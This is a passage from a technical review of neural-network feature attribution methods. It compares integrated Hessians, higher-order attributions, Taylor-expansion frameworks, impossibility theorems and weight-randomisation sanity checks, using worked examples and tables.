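VarGrad depends on second derivatives, but it adds up their squares for each feature, so its scores don't show which features act together. For example, the functions x1·x2 + x3·x4 and x1·x3 + x2·x4 pair the inputs differently. But when all four inputs equal 1, every feature in both functions has a slope of 1, an integrated gradient of 0.5 (with a zero baseline), a SmoothGrad score of 1 and a VarGrad score of σ². Telling the functions apart requires a score for each pair of features.

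The gradients that SmoothGrad and VarGrad sample can also be used to estimate second derivatives of the blurred function, which is the model's output averaged over the noise. For features i and j, the estimate is the slope for i times the noise added to j, averaged over many noisy copies of the input and divided by the noise variance σ². SmoothGrad and VarGrad lose this information because they reduce the samples to one number per feature.

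The simplest score for a pair of features is the pair's entry in the Hessian at x. Deng and colleagues split the Hessian into its diagonal, which describes features acting alone, and the remaining entries, which describe interactions. But at a saturated input, all the entries can be zero. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee avoid this problem with integrated Hessians, which they propose in *Explaining Explanations*.

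### Integrated gradients applied to its own output

The integrated gradient of feature i changes when the input changes, so it is itself a function of the input, φᵢ(x). Janizek and colleagues apply integrated gradients to φᵢ, which divides feature i's attribution among all the features. For two different features, the share that goes to feature j is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ - x0ᵢ)·(xⱼ - x0ⱼ) · ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x0 + αβ·(x - x0)) dα dβ

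with α and β each running from 0 to 1. The first integration, over α, produces φᵢ, and the second, over β, divides it up. Differentiating φᵢ with respect to xⱼ turns the slope inside it into a second derivative. For the diagonal entry Γᵢᵢ, the same formula applies with j = i, plus one more term:

(xᵢ - x0ᵢ) · ∫∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x0 + αβ·(x - x0)) dα dβ

This term arises because φᵢ also contains xᵢ as a multiplier.

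For the product function with a zero baseline, φ₁ and φ₂ both equal x1·x2/2, which is 1 at (2, 1). Integrated gradients splits a product equally between its two features, so applying it to φ₁ and φ₂ gives four entries of 0.5. The formula gives the same result, because the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, the average of αβ is ¼, and 2·1·¼ = 0.5.

Each row sums to that feature's integrated gradient, here 1, and the whole table sums to f(x) - f(x0), here 2. Both facts follow from completeness, since φᵢ is zero at the baseline.

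Diagonal entries can include interaction effects, although *Explaining Explanations* interprets each one as the feature's main effect with its interactions subtracted. The product function is zero if either input is zero, so neither feature has any effect alone, but the diagonal entries still add up to half of the output. Under the split by Deng and colleagues, they would be zero. A non-zero off-diagonal entry reveals an interaction, but its size understates the joint effect.

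The paper's main example is a network that gives a high output when exactly one of its two on-off inputs is on. When both are on, the output returns to its baseline value, and integrated gradients gives both features zero, the same as when both are off. Integrated Hessians gives 5.48 to each feature and -5.48 to each of the two entries for the pair, which shows that the interaction between the features cancels their positive individual effects. The Hessian at the input does not show this because the network is saturated there.

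Integrated Hessians can detect the cancellation because they use second derivatives along the whole path from the baseline to x. Their double integral reduces to a single integral over u, the fraction of the way from the baseline to x, with the Hessian at each point weighted by -u·ln(u). This weight peaks at u ≈ 0.37 and is zero at both ends, so the Hessian at x contributes nothing.

### The vanishing Hessian of ReLU networks

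A ReLU network's class score is linear between the kinks where a ReLU switches on or off, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) represents the ReLU's second derivative as a Dirac delta, a spike at the kink that has an area of 1 and is zero everywhere else.

Software computes the zeros but misses the spike, so for the saturating network the formulas give 0 for the pair and 1.27 and 0.42 on the diagonal. These sum to 1.69, although the output rose by only 1, and adding more sample points doesn't help.

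The interaction exists, though, and we can find it from the definition without second derivatives. With a zero baseline, φ₁ equals x1 while the inputs sum to less than 1, and x1/(x1 + x2) after that. In the second range, raising x2 lowers φ₁. Applying integrated gradients to φ₁ and φ₂ gives:

| Attribution being divided | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 0.88 | -0.13 | 0.75 |
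| φ₂ | -0.13 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The negative entries show that each input adds less when the other has already raised the output.

Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus so that software can detect the second derivatives. The same substitution can smooth a gradient without sampling. They keep the trained weights instead of retraining the network. (The paper's formula for softplus has a misplaced minus sign in the exponent, which would mirror the curve.) The spike in ReLU's second derivative becomes a bump of height b/4, where b is the sharpness, and the path from the baseline crosses this bump gradually. At b = 10, the interaction in the saturating network is -0.127, close to the exact value of -0.130.

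The result explains the softplus network, and whether it also explains the original network depends on b. At b = 1, the interaction shrinks to -0.044, a third of its true size, but the output still rises by exactly 1 and the integrated gradients are still 0.75 and 0.25. A user could therefore confirm that the substitution left the total and the first-order attributions unchanged and still get the interactions badly wrong.

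This weakens the justification in *Explaining Explanations*, which cites *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski et al.) for a proof that the substitution barely changes outputs and first-order attributions. That paper's softplus theorem is also narrower than this claim, because it concerns the noise-averaged gradient of a one-layer network, not the gradient itself.

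Increasing b until the interactions stop changing is a sensible check, but it also sharpens the bump, which makes it easier to miss between sample points. Janizek and colleagues prove that for a one-layer network, the number of points needed grows at most with the square of b. In their tests on random networks with five and ten hidden layers, smoother activations also needed fewer points. Many newer networks avoid the problem because they use smooth activations, such as GELU in DistilBERT, the language model in the paper's examples.

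### Do the pair scores find real interactions?

Janizek and colleagues trained tanh networks on artificial data with known interactions between five features. In one dataset, the label was a sum of ten products whose coefficients ranged in size from 10 down to 1. In the other, it was a similar sum of minima and maxima. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the true interactions in individual examples. The Shapley interaction index is a measure from game theory, calculated by switching features on and off in every combination.

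| Method | Products | Minima and maxima |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the input | 0.008 | -0.086 |

The Hessian's score of 0.008 on products is unexpectedly low. For a sum of products, the second derivatives are the same everywhere, so averaging them along a path changes only their scale. Multiplying the Hessian's entries by both inputs should therefore have given nearly perfect scores. The paper describes the method as doing this, but the result looks like that of a Hessian without the multiplication. Such a Hessian would score the first pair 10 in every example, although 10·x1·x2 is negative half the time. It would also get the average sizes right, which fits the Hessian's correlation of 1.000 on those. If so, the gap on products comes from input multiplication, not the path. Alternatively, the network's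 second derivatives may have been inaccurate at single points.

Both of the better methods scored low on minima and maxima. These functions have kinks much like those of ReLU networks, so the methods may also do poorly on such networks.

The language examples are easier to interpret. DistilBERT correctly classified "this movie was not bad" as positive, with a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A smaller convolutional network classified it as negative and had mostly negative interactions. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the adjectives interact positively with one another even though each makes the review more negative. This is another case of saturation, since going from one adjective to four raised the model's confidence only from 0.9981 to 0.9984, and each adjective had less to add when the others were present.

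Janizek and colleagues also used Integrated Hessians to find a strong negative interaction between the drugs venetoclax and artemisinin in a model of how leukaemia cells respond to drug pairs. They confirmed the interaction with separate data, so in this case the pair score reflected the biology as well as the model.

### Curvature in a saliency map

Second derivatives can also improve the estimate behind a map with one score per feature. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, look for the change Δ to an image that most increases the classifier's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the predicted class's probability. They estimate the increase with a second-order Taylor expansion and subtract a penalty for large changes:

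g·Δ + ½·Δ·HΔ - λ·|Δ|²

Here g is the gradient of the loss, H is its Hessian and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The map consists of the absolute values of the best Δ. Without the Hessian term, the best Δ is proportional to g, so the map is an ordinary saliency map of the loss.

The loss has a useful Hessian even in a ReLU network, because the softmax and the logarithm are curved. Singla and colleagues derive it in closed form:

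H = W · (diag(p) - p·pᵀ) · Wᵀ

The columns of W are the gradients of the class scores, p is the vector of class probabilities, and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities. H is the covariance of the class gradients for a class drawn at random with probabilities p, so it describes how the classes compete for probability. The curvature of the class score is still zero and contributes nothing to H.

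The Hessian for a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has about 23 billion entries. The closed form avoids storing them because it finds the Hessian's main directions from a 1,000-by-1,000 table, with one row per ImageNet class. For ResNet-50, the whole calculation took about 4.2 seconds on one graphics card.

The main result is that adding second derivatives often changes the attribution map very little. If the predicted class has a probability close to 1 and there are many classes, the Hessian is approximately rank one, and its main direction is parallel to the gradient. Adding curvature then only rescales the map, and normalising the map for display removes the difference. The proof assumes that the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes, which is rarely true of real classifiers.

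Singla and colleagues leave the case of few classes open, but the result for two classes follows from their formula. With two classes, the Hessian is p·(1 - p)·v·vᵀ, where p is one class's probability and v is the difference between the two class gradients. The gradient of the loss is also a multiple of v, so curvature has no effect on the normalised map at any confidence level.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the maps with and without curvature were similar when ResNet-50 was confident and differed substantially when it was not. A network with sigmoid activations showed the same trend. The penalty may have contributed to the agreement at high confidence. Singla and colleagues set its weight, λ, to L/2 + 10, where L is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which measures the greatest curvature. This limits how much curvature can stretch the map in one direction relative to another to a factor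 of (L + 20)/20. As confidence approaches 1, L approaches zero and the stretching disappears, whichever direction has the greatest curvature.

For uncertain predictions, they conjecture that the map that includes curvature is more faithful to the model, but judged the maps by eye. The visibly cleaner maps in the paper came from a separate change, a penalty that sets many pixels to exactly zero.

### Higher orders by composing operators

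Integrated Hessians can fail to distinguish an interaction among three features from three pairwise interactions. Janizek and colleagues note that one could apply integrated gradients more than twice, but they don't pursue the idea. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) develops it into a general theory.

Attribution can be treated as an operator Aᵢ that takes a function f and returns another function, the integrated gradient of feature i at every input. Applying two operators gives AᵢAⱼf, which is the same as integrated Hessians, and applying three gives AᵢAⱼAₖf. The operators are linear, and their order doesn't matter. Summing over one index gives the scores of the order below, and summing over all of them gives f(x) - f(x0), where x0 is the baseline. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every score that involves different features is zero.

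Polynomials with a zero baseline illustrate these properties, because Aᵢ multiplies each term by feature i's share of the factors, such as one third for x1·x2·x3. Applying three operators assigns 1/27 of this term to each of the 27 combinations of indices. Only six combinations include all three features, so 22% of a pure three-way effect appears as a three-way score. The rest appears under pairs and single features, which extends the problem with the diagonal of integrated Hessians. For the product function, the third order only divides the output of 2 into eight scores of 0.25.

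Butler and colleagues tested the theory on 500 noisy samples of the function

3·x1·x2·x3 + x4 + x5 + x5·x6 + x6·x7·x8

They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that produces smooth functions, and approximated the integrals with 100 points. The second- and third-order scores recovered the interactions in the formula, and the sums over pairs approximately matched the first-order attributions. They also explained a simple model's valuations of three houses in Taipei. Distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act jointly, while other features contributed separately.

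Both models were smooth, had at most eight inputs and were not neural networks, so the demonstration avoids the vanishing Hessian and most of the computation.

### The price of a score for every pair

A program can multiply the Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without building the full Hessian. One such product gives the second derivatives for one feature paired with all the others, so finding a single feature's interactions takes roughly as much computation as integrated gradients. A complete table needs one product per feature at every sample point. Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points were enough, and often about 50. With 500 features and 300 points, a complete table for one prediction takes 150,000 products, compared with 300 gradients for integrated gradients.

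This still takes less computing time than some alternatives. In their timing test on 1,000 inputs with 500 features, estimating the Shapley interaction index would have taken about 1,000 hours. But a photograph with 150,528 values has over 11 billion pairs, too many for anyone to read even if a computer could score them all. Butler and colleagues draw pair scores as a graph, with features as points and interactions as lines. At the third order, they suggest merging scores such as those for (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2), because the difference between them has no intuitive meaning.

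*How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020) criticises earlier interaction scores as uninterpretable, limited to particular models or lacking an axiomatic basis. It proposes Archipelago, a method that finds groups of interacting features and scores each group. Janizek and colleagues reply that this score measures the group's total contribution, not just the interaction between its features. For the product function, that total is the full output of 2, while the two pair entries of integrated Hessians sum to 1. The total is easier to explain to a user, but it combines interactions with any separate effects the features have.

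Tables of pairwise word interactions can be hard to interpret even for short sentences. Janizek and colleagues report many word pairs in film reviews whose interactions make little intuitive sense. They suggest that the training data may have been too limited, or that the model may have learned effects involving more than two words, which a table of pairs cannot explain.

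## What the formulas share and where they differ

Most of the differences between these methods appear in the two worked functions. The table below lists the attributions, with (0, 0) as the baseline and σ = 0.5 for the methods that add noise.

| Method | Saturating network at (1.5, 0.5), output rises by 1 | Product function at (2, 1), output rises by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, with signs | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |
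| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Integrated gradients, without the multiplication | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.75, 0.25) | (1, 1) |
| Epsilon-LRP | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (0.75, 0.25) | (2, 2) |
| SmoothGrad | (0.079, 0.079) | (1, 2) |
| VarGrad | (0.072, 0.072) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | (0.079, 0.079) | (1.25, 4.25) |

The epsilon and Rescale rules don't cover products of two features, so the table uses the ordinary slopes for them. With a separate rule for products, both methods give (1, 1).

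The top four rows separate the effect of averaging the slope from that of multiplying by the input. On the saturating network, only averaging removes the zeros. Multiplying then gives x1 three times the score of x2, because x1 moved three times as far from the baseline. On the product function, averaging halves both scores, which corrects the double counting. Multiplying makes the scores equal, because x2 has twice the slope of x1 but half its value.

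DeepLIFT matches integrated gradients on the saturating network but not on the product function, because the Rescale rule corrects only the slopes of activation functions and the product function has no activation functions. SmoothGrad gives the same scores as the saliency map on the product function. Its scores differ on the saturating network only because some noisy copies of the input cross the kink.

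### Seo and colleagues' classification

Seo and colleagues classified seven methods by whether their formulas multiply by the input, contain the gradient and contain higher-order derivatives:

| Method | Multiplies by input | Gradient | Higher-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | No | Yes | No |
| Gradient times input | Yes | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Epsilon-LRP | Yes | Yes | No |
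| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | No |
| SmoothGrad | No | Yes | Yes |
| VarGrad | No | No | Yes |

The multiplication column is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish multiplying by the input from multiplying by the input's difference from a baseline. Seo and colleagues use the column to question whether multiplication is necessary, since their SmoothGrad and VarGrad maps looked about as good as maps from the four methods that multiply. But they judged the maps by eye, and the methods also differ in which slopes they use.

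The gradient column groups quantities that can differ widely. For a tanh neuron with an argument of 2, gradient times input uses a slope of 0.07, while epsilon-LRP uses a ratio of 0.48. VarGrad is marked "no" because the gradient at x drops out when one expands the result around x, even though a program that runs VarGrad computes only gradients.

The higher-order column doesn't use the same standard for every method. None of the seven formulas contains a second derivative as written, but SmoothGrad and VarGrad get a "yes" because Seo and colleagues expanded them as Taylor series around x. They did not expand the other methods. Expanding integrated gradients the same way also gives a Hessian term, which accounts for the whole difference between (2, 2) and (1, 1) on the product function.

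Epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT also have higher-order terms when the activation functions are smooth. For the tanh neuron, the Taylor expansion of the ratio g(z)/z starts with the slope, 0.07. Adding the second-derivative term gives 0.21, and adding the third-derivative term gives 0.38. The full series converges to the ratio's value, 0.48. If we expand every method this way, only the saliency map and gradient times input have no higher-order terms.

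Even a consistent column would be misleading for ReLU networks. On the saturating network, derivatives of every order are zero at x, yet four of the seven methods give non-zero scores. They get them by evaluating the network away from x, which a series at x can't represent. A more useful table would therefore separate the slopes a method uses from the terms in its expansion:

| Method | Multiplies by | Slope | Higher derivatives in the expansion around x, if f is smooth | Can detect a change that is flat at x in a ReLU network |
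|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Nothing | At x | None | No |
| Gradient times input | Input | At x | None | No |
| Integrated gradients | Distance from baseline | Average from baseline to x | Second and higher | Yes |
| Epsilon-LRP | Input | Ratio at each activation | Those of the activation functions | No |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | Distance from baseline | Difference quotient at each activation | Those of the activation functions | Yes |
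| SmoothGrad | Nothing | Average over noise | Third, fifth and higher odd orders | If the noise reaches the kink |
| VarGrad | Nothing | Variance over noise | Second and higher, with no first derivative | If the noise reaches the kink |

The two "yes" entries in the last column also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is already on the flat part of the function, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give zero.

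### Sharing out the terms of a Taylor expansion

In *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) analyze every method with one Taylor expansion of f around x. They sort the terms into three kinds: first-order terms, higher-order terms that involve a single feature, and interaction terms that involve several. They then describe each method by which terms it assigns to each feature.

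For example, take f = 3·x1 + x1² + x1·x2 at x = (2, 1) with a zero baseline. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 12 at x, and the expansion around x divides this rise into four terms. Deng and colleagues subtract the input from the baseline, so their terms have the opposite sign. The table compares gradient times input and integrated gradients with occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop in the output.

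| Term | Value | Gradient times input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, x1 | 16 | To x1 | To x1 | To x1 |
| First-order, x2 | 2 | To x2 | To x2 | To x2 |
| Second-order, x1 alone | -4 | Left out | To x1 | To x1 |
| Interaction | -2 | Left out | Left out | Half to each |
| Attributions | | (16, 2) | (12, 2) | (11, 1) |

Only integrated gradients uses every term, so only its attributions sum to 12. In 2021, Deng and colleagues extended the framework to fourteen methods, including the Shapley value and the LRP rules that separate positive and negative contributions.

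The framework shows what a method omits, but the answer depends on the point around which one expands the function. In an expansion around x, occlusion appears to omit interactions. In an expansion around the baseline, the product function is a single interaction term worth 2, and occlusion assigns all of it to each feature, because removing either one lowers the output by 2. The scores are (2, 2) in both cases.

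The two papers also differ on DeepLIFT. The 2020 paper says that DeepLIFT fails to distinguish the higher-order contributions of different features, because each neuron divides all its higher-order terms in proportion to its inputs' contributions. The 2021 paper proves that DeepLIFT equals integrated gradients at each layer. Yet the formulas in both papers give the same scores. Suppose a neuron squares the sum of its inputs, which are 2 and 1, with a zero baseline. Its output is 9, of which 4 comes from the first input alone, 1 from the second alone and 4 from their interaction. Integrated gradients splits the interaction equally and gives (6, 3). DeepLIFT divides the 9 in the ratio 2 to 1, which also gives (6, 3). The 2020 criticism is therefore wrong for a single neuron, although the two methods can still differ over several layers.

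Epsilon-LRP also changed groups between 2020 and 2021. Deng and colleagues first classed it with DeepLIFT as a method that captures higher-order terms, then with gradient times input. The second classification is correct for ReLU networks.

How well does a short expansion describe a real network? Deng and colleagues compared each method's attributions with those from its second-order formula, using models trained on MNIST digits. For integrated gradients, the squared difference was 3.5% of the squared size of the attributions on a fully connected sigmoid network and 40% on a convolutional one. Both networks had only three layers and smooth activations. The expansion itself was the main cause, since its average error in predicting the output change was 8% for the first network and 42% for the second. Second-order terms still helped. On the convolutional network, second-order attributions had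 an infidelity of 0.27, compared with 0.48 for first-order ones. (Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the effect of removing parts of the image.)

Deng and colleagues use the framework to derive three principles for a good method: low approximation error, correct assignment of terms and an unbiased baseline. They judge that gradient times input satisfies none of them, integrated gradients the first two, and expected gradients all three.

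Under the third principle, attributions are averaged over many baselines drawn from a normal distribution centred on x, to avoid favouring features far from a fixed baseline. The problem is that each feature is then as likely to be above its baseline value as below it, so the first-order terms average to zero. In the investment example, both investments would get an attribution of zero. This also follows from completeness, because a linear model's average output at such baselines equals its output at x. Drawing the baselines from the data generally avoids this problem.

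### When the multiplying methods agree

Ancona and colleagues identify a case in which gradient times input, integrated gradients, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion all agree. A method satisfies their Sensitivity-n property if, for every set of n features, the attributions of those features sum to the change in the output when they are set to zero. Completeness with a zero baseline is the case where n is the total number of features.

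Their Proposition 4 states that all five methods satisfy this for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. The methods then give identical attributions, provided that any baseline used is zero. Ancona and colleagues observed this with a shallow network that classified film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of the others.

The product function's output changes by 2 whether we remove x1, x2 or both. Because the features interact, attributions that equal the effect of removing each feature alone sum to 4, which is more than the effect of removing both.

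The four gradient-based methods agree when f is linear, but linearity isn't necessary. For ReLU(x1 - x2) at (2, 1) with a zero baseline, all four give (2, -1), although the function has a kink. Occlusion gives (1, -1), because removing x1 switches the ReLU off and lowers the output only from 1 to 0. The four gradient-based methods also agree in any ReLU network without biases, so Sarpong and Commey's statement that gradient times input satisfies completeness only when f is linear is too strong.

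Methods that don't multiply by the input don't necessarily agree with those that do. In a linear model, the saliency map and SmoothGrad give the weights, and VarGrad gives zero.

### Gradient times input plus a remainder

Deep networks are rarely linear, but a recent theorem suggests that many methods should still give attributions close to gradient times input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that satisfy three axioms: completeness for a fixed baseline, linearity, and zero attribution for features that don't affect the function's output.

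If a function depends on x1 alone, every other feature gets zero, so by completeness x1 gets the whole change in the output. Linearity extends this to weighted sums, where each feature gets its weight times its distance from the baseline. Any function with continuous second derivatives equals its first-order expansion around x plus a remainder R. The expansion is a weighted sum plus a constant, so for each feature i

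attribution for f = (xᵢ - x0ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ + attribution for R

With a zero baseline, the first part is gradient times input. On the product function, this part is (2, 2) for every method that satisfies the axioms. The remainder falls from 2 at the baseline to 0 at x, so its attributions must sum to -2. Integrated gradients divides this into (-1, -1), for a total attribution of (1, 1). A path that raises x1 first divides it into (-2, 0), for a total of (0, 2). The axioms allow both divisions, so the methods differ only in how they attribute the remainder.

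The theorem therefore matters only if the remainder is small. For inputs between 0 and 1, Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the remainder's attribution by L·d·M/2, where d is the number of features and M is the largest curvature of f, measured by its Hessian. L comes from a further condition that if two functions' outputs differ by at most δ everywhere, their attributions may differ by at most L·δ.

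Integrated gradients doesn't meet that condition. The function 0.001·sin(10,000·(x1 - x2)) is a counterexample at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. Its output is always within 0.001 of zero, but its partial derivatives are 10 and -10 all along the line from the baseline, so the attributions are 10 and -10. A higher frequency would make the attributions larger without changing the output's range, so no value of L works. The Shapley value meets the condition because it uses only the function's outputs at a fixed set of points.

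This undermines the paper's interpretation of the bound as generalising earlier findings that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT behave like gradient times input in deep ReLU networks. These networks also lack the required second derivatives. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose approximating the networks with smoothed versions, but near a kink the curvature M grows without limit as the smoothed version approaches the original. On the saturating network, the gradient at x is zero, so all of (0.75, 0.25) would have to come from the remainder.

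They conclude that the axioms are too restrictive and keep only linearity. One of their alternatives scores each feature by the average output over all values of the other features. For the product function on inputs between 0 and 1, the scores are x1/2 and x2/2, which don't generally sum to the change in the output. I don't think the theorem justifies giving up completeness, since axioms that permit both (1, 1) and (0, 2) leave a lot of freedom.

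### What complete methods cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) raises a stronger objection to completeness. The objection applies when people use attributions to infer what a model would do if a feature changed.

The difficulty already arises with one input, u. Compare these functions at u = 2, with a baseline of 0:

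- f(u) = u
- f(u) = 3·ReLU(u) - 4·ReLU(u - 1)

Both start at 0 and end at 2, so every complete method gives u an attribution of 2 in both cases. But the second function peaks at 3 when u = 1 and then falls. Raising u slightly above 2 raises the output of the first function and lowers that of the second. A user can't predict this difference from the attributions, but can from the gradients, which are 1 and -1.

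The theorems extend this to many features by adding a condition that Bilodeau and colleagues call linearity. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature must get the attribution it would get for its own function. The rest of the model then gives no information about that feature's behaviour. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value, are both complete and linear in this sense.

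Suppose a user looks at the attributions to decide whether the output has some property as a feature varies around x, such as rising. A user who ignores the attributions and answers "yes" with probability p is right with probability p when the property holds and 1 - p when it doesn't, and these two probabilities always sum to 1. The theorems show that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, no rule based on a complete and linear method can guarantee a higher sum. Neural networks easily meet this requirement.

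The results apply to algorithmic recourse (finding a change that would alter a decision, such as a loan refusal) and to checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

These are limits on what a method can guarantee across a whole class of models. Trained networks may not behave like the constructed examples, so the limits don't show that integrated gradients is usually no better than guessing on those networks. The limits don't apply to linear models, because dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the baseline gives the weight, and therefore the effect of any change. For infinitesimal changes, the gradient gives the effect by definition. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also proves that the gradient succeeds in some settings where complete and linear methods fail.

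The theorems don't cover gradient times input, SmoothGrad and VarGrad because these methods aren't complete, but that doesn't make them reliable for such questions. VarGrad's scores, for instance, have no sign. The theorems don't directly cover DeepLIFT either, because it depends on how the network computes the function as well as on the function itself, but it gives an attribution of 2 for both functions above.

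The theorems also do not address contribution. In both examples, an attribution of 2 correctly states how much the output rose from the baseline, but using it to predict the effect of the next change in u is a mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the task first, after which running the model on suitably changed inputs may work better than a more complex attribution method. In the example, evaluating the model at u = 2.1 would show how the output changes.

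Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions in the theorems, but it cannot reveal how the model behaves near x. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless describe the result as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

### The five choices in the 2026 taxonomy

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy covers a wider range of methods and organises them by five choices. The last column relates these choices to the methods compared here.

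| Choice | What the user must specify | Where it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | Shapley values |
| Reference | What to compare the prediction with | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Integrated gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | Which nearby inputs to include | SmoothGrad, VarGrad |
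| Conservation rule | What quantity to pass back through the layers | LRP, DeepLIFT |

These five choices don't determine whether a method uses input multiplication, how it combines slopes or whether it uses higher-order derivatives. SmoothGrad and VarGrad can use the same noise and differ only in whether they take the average or the variance of the slopes. Integrated gradients can use the same reference and path with or without the multiplication. The survey's comparison of path methods includes the order of the interactions a method measures, which distinguishes integrated gradients from integrated Hessians, but this order isn't one of the five choices.

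The five choices specify settings that a formula leaves open. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. For example, if two people apply integrated gradients to the same prediction with different baselines, a reader can't tell why their attributions differ unless both people report their baselines.

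## Experiments that separate the choices

Many comparisons of attribution methods change several choices at once. VarGrad ranked far above integrated gradients in ROAR, but the two methods differ in whether they multiply by the input, where they compute the slopes and how they combine them. The subject-verb test replaced the slopes of activations, normalisation and attention together. The experiments described here are more selective, either keeping one choice the same across methods or comparing attributions with effects the researchers knew in advance.

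### Removing random sets of features

Ancona and colleagues turned their Sensitivity-n property into a test. For a given input, a program picks n features at random and adds up their attributions. It then sets those features to zero and records how far the output falls. It repeats this for a hundred random sets, and the score is the correlation between the summed attributions and the falls in output. The researchers averaged this score over about a thousand inputs per dataset, with n ranging from one feature to about 80% of all features.

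The test covers gradient times input, integrated gradients, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion. All five multiply a slope by the input, so the test compares only the slopes. This is true even of occlusion, because setting feature i to zero changes the output by xᵢ times feature i's average slope as that feature alone moves between zero and its value. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope as all the features move together.

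Occlusion did best on single features, whose effects it measures directly, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets of features grew. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP did better on larger sets. The saturating network shows how this can happen, since the effects of removing each input alone sum to only half the effect of removing both. When pixels were removed from an image of a handwritten zero, those ranked highest by occlusion at first had a larger effect than those ranked highest by integrated gradients, but a smaller one after about 20 removals.

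DeepLIFT gave results close to those of integrated gradients on most of the networks but failed on an LSTM, a type of network then common for text. An LSTM's gates multiply internal values, and DeepLIFT handled multiplication poorly, as the earlier example with the product of two ReLUs showed. Later versions address this with separate rules for products.

Gradient times input was good enough on two networks. On the nearly linear film-review network, all the methods agreed. On a fully connected digit classifier with tanh activations, gradient times input matched occlusion better than the other gradient-based methods did, which suggests that the slope at the input was close to the average slope as a single pixel changed. On Inception v3, by far the largest network in the test, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a change.

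The score is a correlation, so it ignores the scale of the attributions. For a sum of squares, x1² + x2² + x3² + ..., gradient times input gives every feature exactly twice its effect. It would score 1 at every set size, even though its attributions sum to twice the output. Sensitivity-n therefore tests whether a method gets the relative sizes right, and users need a separate check for completeness. The test also removes features by setting them to zero, which suits methods with a zero baseline.

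### Scrambling the weights

An attribution should depend on the network it explains. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the maps before and after. They replaced the weights in stages from the output towards the input, using 17 stages for Inception v3. They also tested smaller networks for handwritten digits and for Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures.

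The plain gradient changed substantially as the researchers randomised the network's weights, but guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random. The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network, and measures of visual similarity and rank correlations between absolute values also stayed high. But the rank correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

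In the Inception v3 results, the curves for the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients coincided when signs were kept. The curves for gradient times input and integrated gradients also coincided on structural similarity. Averaging the slope along a path therefore made no visible difference in this comparison, and the bird persisted mainly because the methods multiplied by the photograph.

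A simple calculation shows how much multiplying by the input can make unrelated maps resemble each other. Suppose that two networks have unrelated gradients, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, and that pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The signed gradient-times-input maps then have a correlation of zero, but their absolute values have a correlation of 0.30. If four fifths of the pixels are black, as in a typical handwritten digit, the correlation of the absolute values rises to 0.60, because both maps are zero in the same places. Adebayo and colleagues did a similar experiment, multiplying one image by two sets of random numbers, and also found that the image dominates the result, especially when most of its pixels are zero.

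They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. Their gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. In the gradient times input and integrated gradients maps, many signs changed but the shape of the digit remained, so an analyst could easily have mistaken them for explanations of a properly trained network.

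Some surviving edges come from the gradient itself rather than the multiplication. In a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform region they are all on or all off, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. A plain gradient map of this network therefore traces edges even if the filter is random.

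Kokhlikyan and colleagues turned off input multiplication, which removed about half of the remaining similarity for images but made little difference for text. The sanity check therefore partly tests how people look at pictures.

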